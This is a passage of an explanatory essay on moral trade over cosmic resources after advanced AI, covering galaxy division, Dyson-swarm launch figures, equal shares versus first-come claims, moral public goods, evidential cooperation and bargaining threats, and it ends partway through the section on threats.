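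This has to be true of nearly everyone who has resources to bargain with. If 1% of people want as many galaxies as they can get, for whatever reason, they will compete with the 0.1% for the galaxies that everyone else is willing to sell. They would have ten times as much to offer, so they could expect to get about ten times as many.

### Wanting galaxies for status or ideology

People who never intend to leave Earth may still want to own more galaxies than their rivals, or to fill distant galaxies with temples. In the model, W is low for these people because they would not give up many distant galaxies for a larger part of the Milky Way.

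Of the groups with these motives, those that want status may be easier to bargain with. If two rivals own 1,000 and 900 galaxies, and each cares only about how their collection compares with the other's, they could both sell 99% of their galaxies and keep ten and nine, the same ratio as before. They would need a way to check that neither secretly kept more, but the deal would free 1,881 galaxies for someone who wanted to use them. A movement that wants as many temples as possible can't make this deal, because it loses something with every galaxy it gives up.

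Groups that care mainly about what happens nearby may also conflict with each other, and the size of the universe doesn't make these conflicts easier to resolve. If two communities both want to decide how people on Earth should live, giving one of them a distant galaxy won't settle the dispute, because neither wants it.

### Objecting to what others do far away

Trade depends partly on whether people regard what happens in a distant galaxy as worthless or as bad. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasted a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures are recognisably human in their values, with the view that great futures must be radically different from humanity today. Someone with the first view might think a galaxy run by AI successors contains nothing they value. They can ignore it and enjoy their own region if they think it is merely worthless, but if they think its existence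 is terrible, moving it further away doesn't help.

People who want the cosmos left untouched clearly conflict with utilitarians who want to settle distant galaxies, since whether a galaxy is settled or left alone, one side loses. These preservationists include some environmentalists and, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* notes, some people whose main concern is suffering. They might even trade away parts of the Milky Way to keep distant galaxies empty.

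The scale of the conflict depends on how much a group wants to preserve. Protecting the most beautiful 1% of galaxies would reduce what utilitarians could achieve by about 1%, while protecting all of them would reduce it to nearly nothing. Suffering-focused objectors may be easier to satisfy than environmentalists. If they oppose settlement because they expect it to spread suffering, a reliable way to prevent that suffering could remove most of their objection, but an environmentalist who thinks barren planets have value in themselves would still object to a perfectly happy colony.

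Enforcing the preservation of distant galaxies would be a vast project. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out in *Eternity in six hours* that, because the universe is expanding, a group leaving fast enough could get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch it. A dominant group that wanted to prevent such escapes would do best to reach the galaxies first, and would have to cover most of the reachable universe with "police probes". It might need to do this even if it wanted to leave the galaxies alone, although the probes could be inconspicuous.

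The people Moorhouse described ask for much less. They want others to avoid only what they find repugnant, and he suggested that they might secure this through trade. How much others must give up depends on what these people find repugnant. A hedonist gives up nothing by accepting a ban on torture, because the hedonist wants to maximise pleasure anyway. But if near-concern people abhor a galaxy full of machines that only produce bliss, they may be asking the hedonist to give up what the hedonist considers the best possible use of that galaxy.

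They would also need to know that distant colonies were keeping the agreement. News would travel slowly, as Tomasik pointed out, and any punishment could come millions of years too late. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also mentions that computers running blissful minds might look much the same from space as computers running something else.

Forethought suggests that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI, called a "nightwatchman", to enforce a short universal code. Colonists would have to respect property rights, avoid doing anything that could destroy the universe, and not create astronomical amounts of suffering. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, inspect how the colonists used their computers, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked.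 Two people in different galaxies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract between them.

This would answer many near-concern objections, but it carries large risks. If the first version of the code were bad and hard to change, colonies could be stuck with it for ever, and a flaw shared by every nightwatchman could affect every colony at once. Some people would also see constant surveillance as a serious loss of freedom. Even the proposal's supporters at Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

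Even a narrow code needs definitions. A reader discussing *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence, noted that its supplement on space governance accepts that torture and slavery are hard to define, and lists what counts as a negative experience among the problems. Groups that disagree about which minds can suffer would have to settle that question before a machine could enforce the code.

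### Separate regions or one compromise everywhere?

Groups could instead agree on a single kind of society and build it everywhere. Some people who favour a highly optimised future worry that its supporters will drift into such a compromise because their real hopes sound strange and uncooperative. The compromise could fall far short of the best use of resources and still be too weird for everyone else. On this view, it would be better for the optimisers to fully optimise their own share of the universe while other groups do what they want with theirs, under rules that prevent extreme suffering.

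Two groups can both do better by dividing the galaxies than by adopting a compromise everywhere. Suppose the optimisers control 10% of the galaxies, other people control 90%, and both groups have linear values. The optimisers value a galaxy devoted to the compromise at 5% of one devoted to their ideal, and the others value it at 40% of one devoted to theirs. If every galaxy is devoted to the compromise, the optimisers get 5% of the value they would get if every galaxy were devoted to their ideal, and the others get 40%. If each group instead devotes its own galaxies to its ideal, they get 10% and 90%.

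In general, a group with linear values prefers the compromise only if the compromise is worth more to it than its own share of the galaxies. Two groups' shares add up to 1, so both can prefer the compromise only if its values to the two groups total more than 1. Here the total is 0.45. The earlier hybrid good, a society that is both blissful and wise, was worth 0.9 to each side, for a total of 1.8. The case for separate regions therefore depends on whether the best futures are so specific that any mixture loses most of their value.

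Separation is less attractive to a tiny minority. With only 0.1% of the galaxies, the optimisers would achieve 0.001 on their own, so even this poor compromise would be fifty times better for them. But the majority would have no reason to accept the compromise, because it could achieve 0.999 by keeping its own galaxies. A minority that small would do better to look for a change that the majority hardly minds, or to buy galaxies from people who don't want them.

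Separation is even more attractive when some people care only about what is nearby. If the other 90% of people want only the Milky Way, they can get nearly everything they want without using most of their share, and they can sell the rest to the optimisers. No single design for every galaxy could serve both groups as well.

### Competition for nearby matter and energy

People who care about distant galaxies need nearby resources to reach them. Early in the expansion, they would therefore want the solar system's matter and energy, which people concerned with nearby things care about most.

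Armstrong and Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much an expansion might need. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a *Dyson swarm*, a huge collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the energy to mine the planet and build more collectors, which supply the energy to mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit. Because mining keeps speeding up, the machines finish with Mercury in about 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four.

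The swarm then powers the launch of small probes towards every reachable galaxy. Each carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials when it arrives. The fastest probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count. Forty probes head towards each galaxy, because collisions with dust would destroy most of them. The whole launch takes at most six hours of the Sun's output, depending on which rockets slow the probes down.

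On these figures, people who care about near things would lose little by being generous. A minority entitled to a thousandth of the swarm's power could launch all its probes in 250 days, or it could borrow the whole swarm for six hours and then leave it to everyone else. People who value Mercury as it is would still object. So would people on Earth if the builders left no gaps in the swarm, because it would block their sunlight.

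The conflict would be much more serious if the probes had to be heavier. With 500-ton probes instead of 30-gram ones, the launch would take about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, and a minority with a thousandth of the Sun's power would need at least 750,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure of their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as much large dust, probes would have difficulty traveling beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The near and distant groups would then have to share a much smaller region, and the easy division would lose most of its appeal.

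Groups may also compete for nearby resources for the power they bring. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever starts the first Dyson swarm would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI development had already settled who was in control. If so, a group that wanted nothing beyond Earth would have good reason to stop others from building a swarm, even if they asked for only a few hours of sunlight. *How to make the future better* likewise gives the chance to grab unowned resources in the solar system as a reason space governance could be important.

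A race would also waste resources. If whoever arrives first can keep a galaxy, each group has a reason to put more resources into speed, because arriving second is worth nothing. Extra speed can take enormous resources. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion-powered probe carrying 30 grams must weigh about 14 tonnes at launch if it has to slow down from 80% of the speed of light, and more than a billion tonnes if it has to slow down from 99%. Better rockets would reduce the launch weight, and Forethought thinks it is unclear how much a race would waste. In the worst case, racers would use up much of what they were competing for, and the groups that cared most about acquiring resources would win.

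### Patience and risk

Groups that care about distant things lose little by waiting while people negotiate, provided everyone waits. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), a signal leaving today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.6 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens this limit by about one light year. If galaxies are spread evenly, a one-year delay puts about one in 5.5 billion permanently out of reach, or three or four of the 20 billion within reach today. A thousand years of negotiation would put about 3,600 galaxies out of reach, a negligible fraction of the total even for groups whose values are linear in resources. But a group that waits alone may find the galaxies already taken.

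Differences in patience could also make it much easier to divide near and distant resources between the groups. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, is about six million light years away, so a ship would take at least six million years to get there. Someone who values benefits 0.1% less for each year of delay values a benefit today more than 20 trillion times as much as the same benefit in 31,000 years. In the model, a minority with 0.1% of everything could acquire all 20 billion distant galaxies if W were about 20 trillion. Even slightly impatient people should therefore be willing to trade away their distant galaxies for very little. They would also care little about most of the Milky Way, so the minority would have to offer them resources close to the Sun.

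Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Suppose that each of three distant galaxies has a 50% chance of already being occupied by aliens. A person who wants only a safe home might trade claims to all three for one galaxy that is certainly available. Someone with linear values would accept, because the three claims are worth 1.5 galaxies on average. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that after many such trades, people with nonlinear values would have few resources. They may be content with this unless they later change their minds about what they want.

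### First come or equal shares?

In the model, the minority starts with the same share of every resource. Whether it would in reality depends on how people first acquire claims to space. Lawyers already face a small version of this problem with asteroids and the Moon. The Space Review describes a debate about space mining between supporters of "first-come-first-served" and those who regard space resources as the "common heritage of mankind", to be shared for the benefit of all.

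A first-come, first-served rule for claiming resources favors people who are eager to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg mention total utilitarians, space enthusiasts and some religious groups as likely to go first. If near-concern people stayed at home, the utilitarians could acquire distant galaxies without having to buy them. But they would have to get there before every other group that wanted to expand, and they would have no advantage in that race even if their moral views were correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a rule could give nearly everything to a few people who were especially willing and able to grab it.

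Suppose the race has a single winner and the minority has a 0.1% chance of winning. Its average share is the same as under an equal division, but it will almost certainly get nothing and have nothing to trade. Under an equal division, it is certain to get 0.1% and can try to trade for more.

If the eight billion people alive today divided 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get two and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that, if people could not easily trade these shares, many galaxies would go to owners who had no use for them, wasted them or used them to do harm. *Splitting the Sun Equally* considers dividing the Sun's energy instead. One ten-billionth of that energy is about 2,000 times as much as all of humanity uses today, far more than anyone needs for personal luxury. The paper suggests letting people assign their shares directly to large projects, such as space habitats. A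 minority that cares about distant things could then combine its shares to launch probes, without asking the majority to contribute.

Equal shares lead to the easy division only if people can sell them, and some people think they should not be able to. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to space and can sell them for assets on Earth. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to this because those who were rich before advanced AI end up with far more of the cosmos, permanently. The essay compares this to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

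The essay mainly argues that owning more galaxies can let a person live longer. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so a person with one galaxy might have to die a thousand times sooner. The essay therefore proposes that nobody be able to sell, mortgage or lease their share. It acknowledges that this would block some mutually beneficial trades, but predicts that nearly everyone would find a use for their galaxies, even if they only mined them and sent the output home.

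This rule would protect people from bad bargains, but it would also block the trade that makes the easy division possible. In the model, a minority that starts with 0.1% of the distant galaxies would never have more. The majority would have to keep the other 99.9%, and might use them in ways the minority considers almost worthless. A less strict rule could guarantee everyone enough for a very long life and let them sell the rest. On linear values, the protected part would have to be small.

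People could also postpone part of the decision. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each more distant shell to a later competition or civic process. The AI 2040 scenario's supplement considers releasing 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. This would give people time to discover what they want before they sell their shares. A reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim extra shares in later rounds. The essay's author replied that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one owner.

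All these schemes assume that people will respect the claims. *On owning galaxies* argues that expecting today's property rights to survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI shows a lack of imagination. If they don't survive, a majority that cares about near things could hold legal title to most of the universe but be unable to sell any of it.

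## Can trade work when every group always wants more?

Two groups can easily divide the universe if one of them soon has enough. Groups with linear values never have enough, because they value each additional galaxy as much as the last. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if society could prevent groups from threatening to destroy what others value, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. This is a large exception if the correct view is linear, as total utilitarianism is. In February 2026, MacAskill and two Forethought colleagues, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, proposed a kind of trade that works best when everyone's values are linear.

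### Why linear values leave little to trade

Even an excellent hybrid good, which satisfies several views at once, offers limited gains to equal partners with linear values. Suppose two people each control a galaxy. By their own standards, each starts with half the value that both galaxies could provide. If they find a hybrid that is 99.999% ideal on both views and build it everywhere, each gets almost twice as much value as before, and no deal could more than double the value for both. For a hundred equal parties to gain a hundredfold, they would need a hybrid nearly optimal on all hundred views. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor don't expect one to exist in most cases.

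A hybrid is worthwhile only if both groups consider it better than dividing the galaxies between them. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described two utilitarians who disagree about what flourishing is. They can gain from trade only if some kind of life is more than 50% as good as the ideal on both views. He guesses that there usually isn't one, because the best things are probably far better than the next best.

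Ada and Ben, the utilitarians who favour serenity and elation respectively, have this problem. If each controls half the galaxies and values the other's half at 5% of their own, each achieves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 of the value they would get from controlling every galaxy. If they instead fill every galaxy with people who are serene half the time and elated the other half, each still achieves 0.525. They gain only if feeling serenity and elation at the same time is better than alternating between them.

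People whose moral views have almost converged may gain less from trade than people whose views are far apart. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she has more to gain from a deal with Claudia because a society can worship Annie's god and also protect its forests. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once.

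The timing of the bargain matters too. Many people may want comfort and security strongly, and extra galaxies only weakly but without limit. If they bargain before they are rich, a deal could give them most of what they want by making them comfortable and secure. Once they already have that, the only thing left to offer them is more galaxies.

### How much would altruists control?

If trade adds little, the value of the future on a linear view depends mainly on how much that view's supporters own before trading. Few people today want anything on the scale of galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But superintelligent advice and great wealth could lead many others to act on linear values too, including selfish ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in N people is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people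 with linear preferences of any kind.

If N is 1,000, for example, altruists are 0.1% of the population but 1% of the people with linear preferences. If everyone else sold their distant galaxies cheaply, people with linear preferences would own nearly all of them, and the altruists would own about 1%. That is ten times their original share, but the future would be worth only about 0.01, even if all the altruists held the correct view. One person in 20 would have to be altruistic for altruists to control half the galaxies.

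If all the altruists will have linear preferences, the guess amounts to assuming that about a tenth of people will. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no data for this. If everyone came to have linear preferences, the altruists' tenfold advantage would disappear.

### A good that everyone values a little

In the trades above, each party wants only one thing. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider people who also care slightly about something they all value. In their example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with "consensium". Consensium is whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares, perhaps civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Everyone values both goods linearly. They value their own self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium, and other people's self-sims hardly at all.

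Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of their own self-sims at 1,000 and any galaxy of consensium at 1, no matter who made it. Someone acting alone will choose self-sims. But if everyone makes consensium, each person gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by their own standards, although nobody has become less selfish. Under these assumptions, any group of more than 1,000 people would benefit from such a deal.

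Consensium is a *consensus good*, which everyone in the group values, while self-sims are an *idiosyncratic good*, which only one person values. Because the parties all value consensium, they don't need to invent a hybrid good. Each new participant adds to the gains from trade, whereas a hybrid good gets harder to find with each view it has to satisfy.

The underlying idea goes back at least to 1962, when the economist Milton Friedman wrote that someone distressed by poverty benefits equally no matter who pays to relieve it, so people might be willing to give only if everyone else does. Paul Christiano later named the idea in *Moral public goods*, which describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Suppose each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves, and that a 1% change in income matters equally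 to rich and poor. If one noble gives away 1% of their income, the peasants' incomes rise by only 0.01%, so the gift isn't worth it to the noble. If every noble gives 1%, the peasants' incomes rise by 10%, which each noble values more than the 1% they gave up. A reader calculated that these nobles would support a common tax of up to 90%.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work through a case in which people have ordinary needs. Each person's utility is

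u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what they spend on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is what they spend on their own self-sims, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and a unit of each good costs $1.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion − $400 | $0 |
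| 10 billion people with equal wealth, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal wealth, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The entries come from comparing what one more dollar adds to utility in each use:

1. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which shrinks as x grows. A dollar spent on self-sims always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on consensium adds 5 × 10⁻¹².
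2. The ruler buys basics until 1/(2√x) falls to 0.025, at x = 400. The rest goes to self-sims, because they always beat consensium.
3. Without coordination, each of the 10 billion people has $10,000 and makes the same comparison. They each spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.
4. With coordination, a person who gives up $1 gets $10 billion of consensium, because everyone else gives up $1 too. This adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. It also beats basics once 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05, at x = 100. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

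People who coordinate will buy consensium only if their number times 5 × 10⁻¹² exceeds 0.025, which requires more than 5 billion people. With 4.9 billion people, consensium would get nothing, and with 5.1 billion it would get nearly everything. The threshold equals the ratio between the values people place on the two goods. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

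Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. Anyone who ruled alone would have a utility of about 2.5 trillion, so the coordinated world is far from what any individual would most like. But it devotes 99% of all resources to what everyone values morally. If consensium is also best according to the correct moral view, this is a near-best future.

One reader of *Moral public goods* doubted that real people are charitable enough to support redistribution but not enough to give anything on their own. In the linear model with 10 billion people, this combination describes a very wide range of people, including anyone who values self-sims more than consensium but less than 10 billion times as much.

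### Who would pay?

Anyone in the last row of the table would do even better by keeping their money while the others paid. They would get 495 from the others' consensium and 260 from their own spending, for a total of 755 instead of 505. If everyone did this, nobody would fund consensium and they would all be back at 260.

Governments deal with free-riding by collecting taxes, but this makes people pay for goods they don't care about, and a majority may refuse to fund what a minority values. Another approach is to charge those who benefit, as lighthouse owners may once have charged ships when they came into harbour. This is impossible when the benefit is being glad that a distant civilisation is happy, because nobody can stop people who haven't paid from being glad. Social pressure can help, though Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think it works best in communities of hundreds or thousands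 of people.

They at first hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary agreements work, since it could make promises credible and negotiation easy. The obvious tool is an assurance contract, in which people agree to pay only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but gives people a reason to let others pay.

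In their model, 1,000 people value consensium 1% as much as self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1. The resulting $900 of consensium is worth $9 to each person, so signatories gain $8 and everyone else gains $9. A signature helps the signatory only if exactly 899 other people sign. If 900 or more others sign, it wastes a dollar. When everyone uses the same strategy, they are willing to leave the choice to chance only if

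8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

Each person then signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

Larger groups do better if the value people place on consensium stays the same, because the benefit of a successful contract grows faster than the chance of casting the decisive signature shrinks. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as self-sims, the contract has a 99% chance of success. If they value it only 0.001% as much, a successful contract would still give each person $900 of value for $1, but the equation gives it a chance of about one in a thousand. (The paper prints 0.001%, apparently meaning a probability of 0.001.) For the 10 billion people in the table, the same equation implies that each would sign with a probability of about 80%, so a contract that needed 90% of them would have essentially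 no chance.

The organisers could instead choose 900 people in advance and make the contract depend on all of them signing. Each would know their signature was decisive, but the contract would again fail if one person refused. Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people still free-ride, hoping it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which attracts donors by matching their gifts, needs someone else to supply the matching money.

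Forethought's paper also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that no voluntary mechanism can guarantee that everyone contributes to a public good from which nobody can be excluded. The proof covers only some mechanisms in which people decide once. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor have spent less time on repeated arrangements, in which people can see who contributed before, and they think one of these might work.

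### Choosing not to care

Superintelligence could make a unanimous contract less fragile by predicting who would sign and offering it only to them. But advanced technology might also let people change their own values. Someone who expects such an offer could remove their concern for consensium beforehand. The organisers would predict the refusal and leave this person out, and the others would still pay. This serves the person's original values very well, because they get the consensium and keep their money. Since everyone has the same incentive, they might all stop caring about consensium, and nobody would fund it.

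The organisers could respond by committing in advance to a contract that requires a signature from everyone who ever cared. Anyone who made themselves stop caring would then ruin the deal, which would be bad by their original values. But this works only if the organisers can verify what people used to value and commit before those values change. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor worry that this would become a race between organisers and potential contributors, and they suspect the problem may have no solution.

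A compulsory tax mostly removes this incentive, because people have to pay it regardless of their values. They might still want to become the sort of person who votes against the tax, but one vote rarely changes the result in a large population. This is one reason Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor currently prefer taxation to voluntary contracts.

### Would people respond to a better price?

Coordination helps only if people buy more of a consensus good when it becomes cheaper, and real donors may not. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor observe that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they thought. Donors may devote a fixed share to doing good.

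With the utility function ln x + w ln y, people give away the same share however rich they become. If y is the amount of consensium their own contribution produces, the price doesn't affect that share either. Coordination with N people turns a contribution of c into Nc, but ln(Nc) = ln N + ln c, and the ln N term doesn't affect their choice because it is the same whatever they give. If everyone gives 10%, the future is worth only about 0.1, even if they all support the right cause.

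This pattern of giving a fixed share could result from a compromise between a person's selfish and moral parts, if both have equal bargaining power and logarithmic returns. If the moral part instead has linear values, the person gives a larger share as they become richer. Today's donors may therefore give fixed shares even if people who own galaxies would not. If those people would also give fixed shares, coordination will not change how much they give.

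People who do respond to price may still fund less consensium than a single ruler would. Suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, and the same total wealth belongs either to one ruler or to 10,000 people in equal shares. The ruler spends about 1% of it on consensium. Without coordination, the 10,000 people spend about 0.0001%, because each has much less money and their own wants are far from satisfied. With coordination, they spend about 99%. For utility functions like this one, dividing wealth makes things much better if people can coordinate, but worse if they can't.

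For some utility functions, the ruler spends more on consensium than even a group that coordinates. Forethought's example is u = min(1, x) + kg, where x is what a person keeps, g is total spending on consensium, and k is between 0 and 1. Each person wants one unit of resources for themselves and no more. A ruler who owns B units keeps one and spends B − 1 on consensium. If N people share the same wealth and Nk is less than 1, each keeps one unit, so together they spend B − N. With 12 units, the ruler spends 11 and a group of 10 spends 2. With a million units, the ruler spends 999,999 and the group 999,990, so the difference would hardly matter in a very rich future. The people in this example are also easily satisfied, so they would be good partners for ordinary moral trade.

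### Cooperation with people nobody can reach

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor's other proposal, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, needs neither taxes nor contracts. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) credits the idea to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Oesterheld.

Treutlein introduces it with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are two computer programs with identical code that can't communicate. If one cooperates, the other almost certainly will too. According to *causal decision theory*, this is no reason to cooperate, because neither program's choice affects the other's. According to *evidential decision theory*, it is a reason, because an agent should consider what its choice indicates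 about the world as well as what it causes. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) states that two evidential agents can cooperate if they think they are likely to reach the same decision.

If the universe is big enough, it may contain vast numbers of beings who reason much as we do, too far away ever to interact with us. Someone who chooses self-sims gains evidence that these beings will choose self-sims too, but theirs are worthless to that person unless they are exact copies. Someone who chooses consensium gains evidence that the others will also choose consensium, and values all of it. The gain from cooperating therefore depends on this ratio, with each agent weighted by how closely their decision is correlated with one's own:

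(correlated agents who share one's consensus values) / (correlated agents who share one's idiosyncratic values).

This could change what the ruler in the table does. Suppose a trillion similar rulers elsewhere also value consensium, and choosing it raises the probability that each of them will do so by one percentage point. In expectation, the choice adds 10 billion other contributors. Each dollar spent on consensium is then worth about 0.05 to the ruler instead of 5 × 10⁻¹², so the ruler keeps $100 for basics and spends the rest on consensium. Forethought's paper suggests that the real multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. Free-riding is no longer tempting, because a person who keeps their money should expect the others to keep theirs.

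The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **A very large and varied universe.** MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the standard assumption in cosmology implies an infinite one.
- **People who accept evidential decision theory or something similar.** A convinced causal decision theorist will buy self-sims however many similar beings there are.
- **Correlated choices among people who want different things.** If the people who reason as I do nearly all share my idiosyncratic values as well, cooperation adds little. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree with each other about how closely reasoning and values go together.
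- **Concern for what happens out of reach.** People who value flourishing only in their own region gain nothing from consensium beyond it. In Treutlein's model, agents also have to value the universe as a sum of what happens in its parts. Total utilitarians do this, but people who care about average wellbeing across the universe do not.

In Treutlein's model, uncertainty about other agents' values can reduce the gains from trade. Each agent weighs what it gains from other kinds of agent against what its own kind gives up. If an agent thinks 90% of the others share its values, a sacrifice by its own kind counts nine times as much as an equal gain from the rest. In an example with two kinds of agent and square-root returns, halving the probability that another agent has different values cuts the gains to about a quarter. The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns.

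The cooperators also need to settle on a compromise without talking to each other. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values, or some of them could do better without anyone doing worse. He thinks Nash's bargaining rule might be a natural choice, but it can be unstable because some cooperators may do better by leaving and cooperating only among themselves. If everyone already shares one consensus good, there is much less to settle, but beings with different histories may not share one.

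MacAskill worries that the goals many civilisations share may not be very valuable. Almost every civilisation needs knowledge, survival and a growing population, and may come to value them for their own sake. If happiness is what matters, evidential cooperation could lead civilisations to spend enormous resources on things that are only a means to it. He finds evidential cooperation exciting but wants to act on "considerations much more robust than that". It relies on guesses about which decision theory future people will accept and what they will believe about the cosmos.

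### What people would still have to agree on

Moral public goods require some convergence, because people with no moral values in common have no consensus good to fund. The proposal applies to people who share a moral aim but mostly want other things. If they fully agreed and cared about nothing else, they would fund that aim without a deal.

People may also coordinate on something narrower than consensium. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, 1 billion of whom belong to the same nation. The nationalist values a dollar of self-sims at 1, a dollar that benefits the nation at 0.01 and a dollar of consensium at 0.0001. Joining the other nationalists makes each dollar worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to the nationalist, while joining everyone makes it worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. In general, a person prefers the smaller group if its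 size times the value they place on its good is greater than the same product for the larger group.

Rival religions have the same problem. If two equally large religions divide the world, each believer will prefer to fund their own religion unless they value consensium more than half as much as worship of their own god. A hybrid good has to meet the same 50% condition. So moral public goods can redirect spending when a million people each have a different private obsession, but they do much less when people already belong to a few large movements.

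Moral disagreement can cause trouble even when no movement is large. Suppose the million galaxy owners belong to 100 equal factions, each with its own idea of the best moral good. A faction's 10,000 members can agree to fund its ideal, which gives each member 10,000 instead of the 1,000 from self-sims. If every faction does this and only one is right, the correct view gets 1% of the galaxies.

The factions might instead find a compromise that each values at 5% of its ideal. If everyone funds it, each person gets 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000, so they would all prefer this to funding their separate ideals. But the future would then be worth only 0.05 on the correct view. Coordination favours a good that many people value a little, which may be far from the best use of resources. The future is mostly great only if the good they choose is at least half as good as the best one on the correct view.

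Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor accept that people could coordinate on the wrong thing. Humans may care most about minds like their own, for example, even if other kinds of mind could have more joy and freedom for the same resources. People could also fund things that the three writers would consider worthless, such as nature reserves across large parts of space, or worse than nothing, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. The writers are more hopeful if moral realism is true, since many people might then place at least some value on whatever is impartially best. If subjectivism is true, a person can be hopeful only if most people's reflective values turn out to be close to that person's own.

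### How much of the 2025 pessimism remains?

The 2025 essay gives two reasons for pessimism about linear views. People may not discover what is best, and even if they do, they may not care enough about it to give up what they want for themselves. Moral public goods help with the second problem. If a group is large enough and can make its members contribute, they only need to value the right good a thousandth or a millionth as much as their private projects, rather than enough to devote most of their resources to it when acting alone.

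This could greatly change the outcome in the example where N is 1,000. Committed altruists own only 1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences. But if the owners of the other 99% also care a little about the right good, and the group is large enough, they could all agree to fund it and reach a near-best future. If people who care about the right good own only half of all resources, their deal could produce a future worth about 0.5. The other half might go to self-sims or rival causes.

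The proposal also weakens the argument that, even if moral realism is true, people might learn the moral truth and carry on as before. A weak desire to do what is right could be enough, although people who don't care at all would still have no reason to contribute. It also helps if those who do care share a concern for whatever turns out to be best, because they could then agree to fund the best use of the galaxies before they know what it is, as long as they also agree on how to find out.

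The other reason for pessimism largely remains. If people's reflective values differ in the detailed ways MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, even very generous people would want different things done with the galaxies. Ada and Ben already want to devote everything to what they think is best, so becoming less selfish would not help them agree.

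## How do threats change the outcome for each kind of moral view?

When groups bargain, one could commit to making the world worse by another's standards unless the other hands over resources. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such threats could destroy most of the value of a future shaped by trade, or even make it worse than extinction. The damage depends heavily on which moral view is correct.

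### Threats and trades

Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care at all. If Alice runs a cruel farm because it is profitable, Bob can pay her to run a kinder one, and both prefer the result. But suppose Alice has no interest in farming and threatens to breed and mistreat a million animals unless Bob funds projects he considers worthless. Bob can pay and lose the money, or refuse and risk the cruelty. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice in it. In a trade, by contrast, both sides agree that the deal and the means of enforcing it leave the world no worse.

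The difference depends on what Alice would have done if she had expected nothing from Bob. This is often hard to know, which is the problem of counterfactual trust that Ord described.

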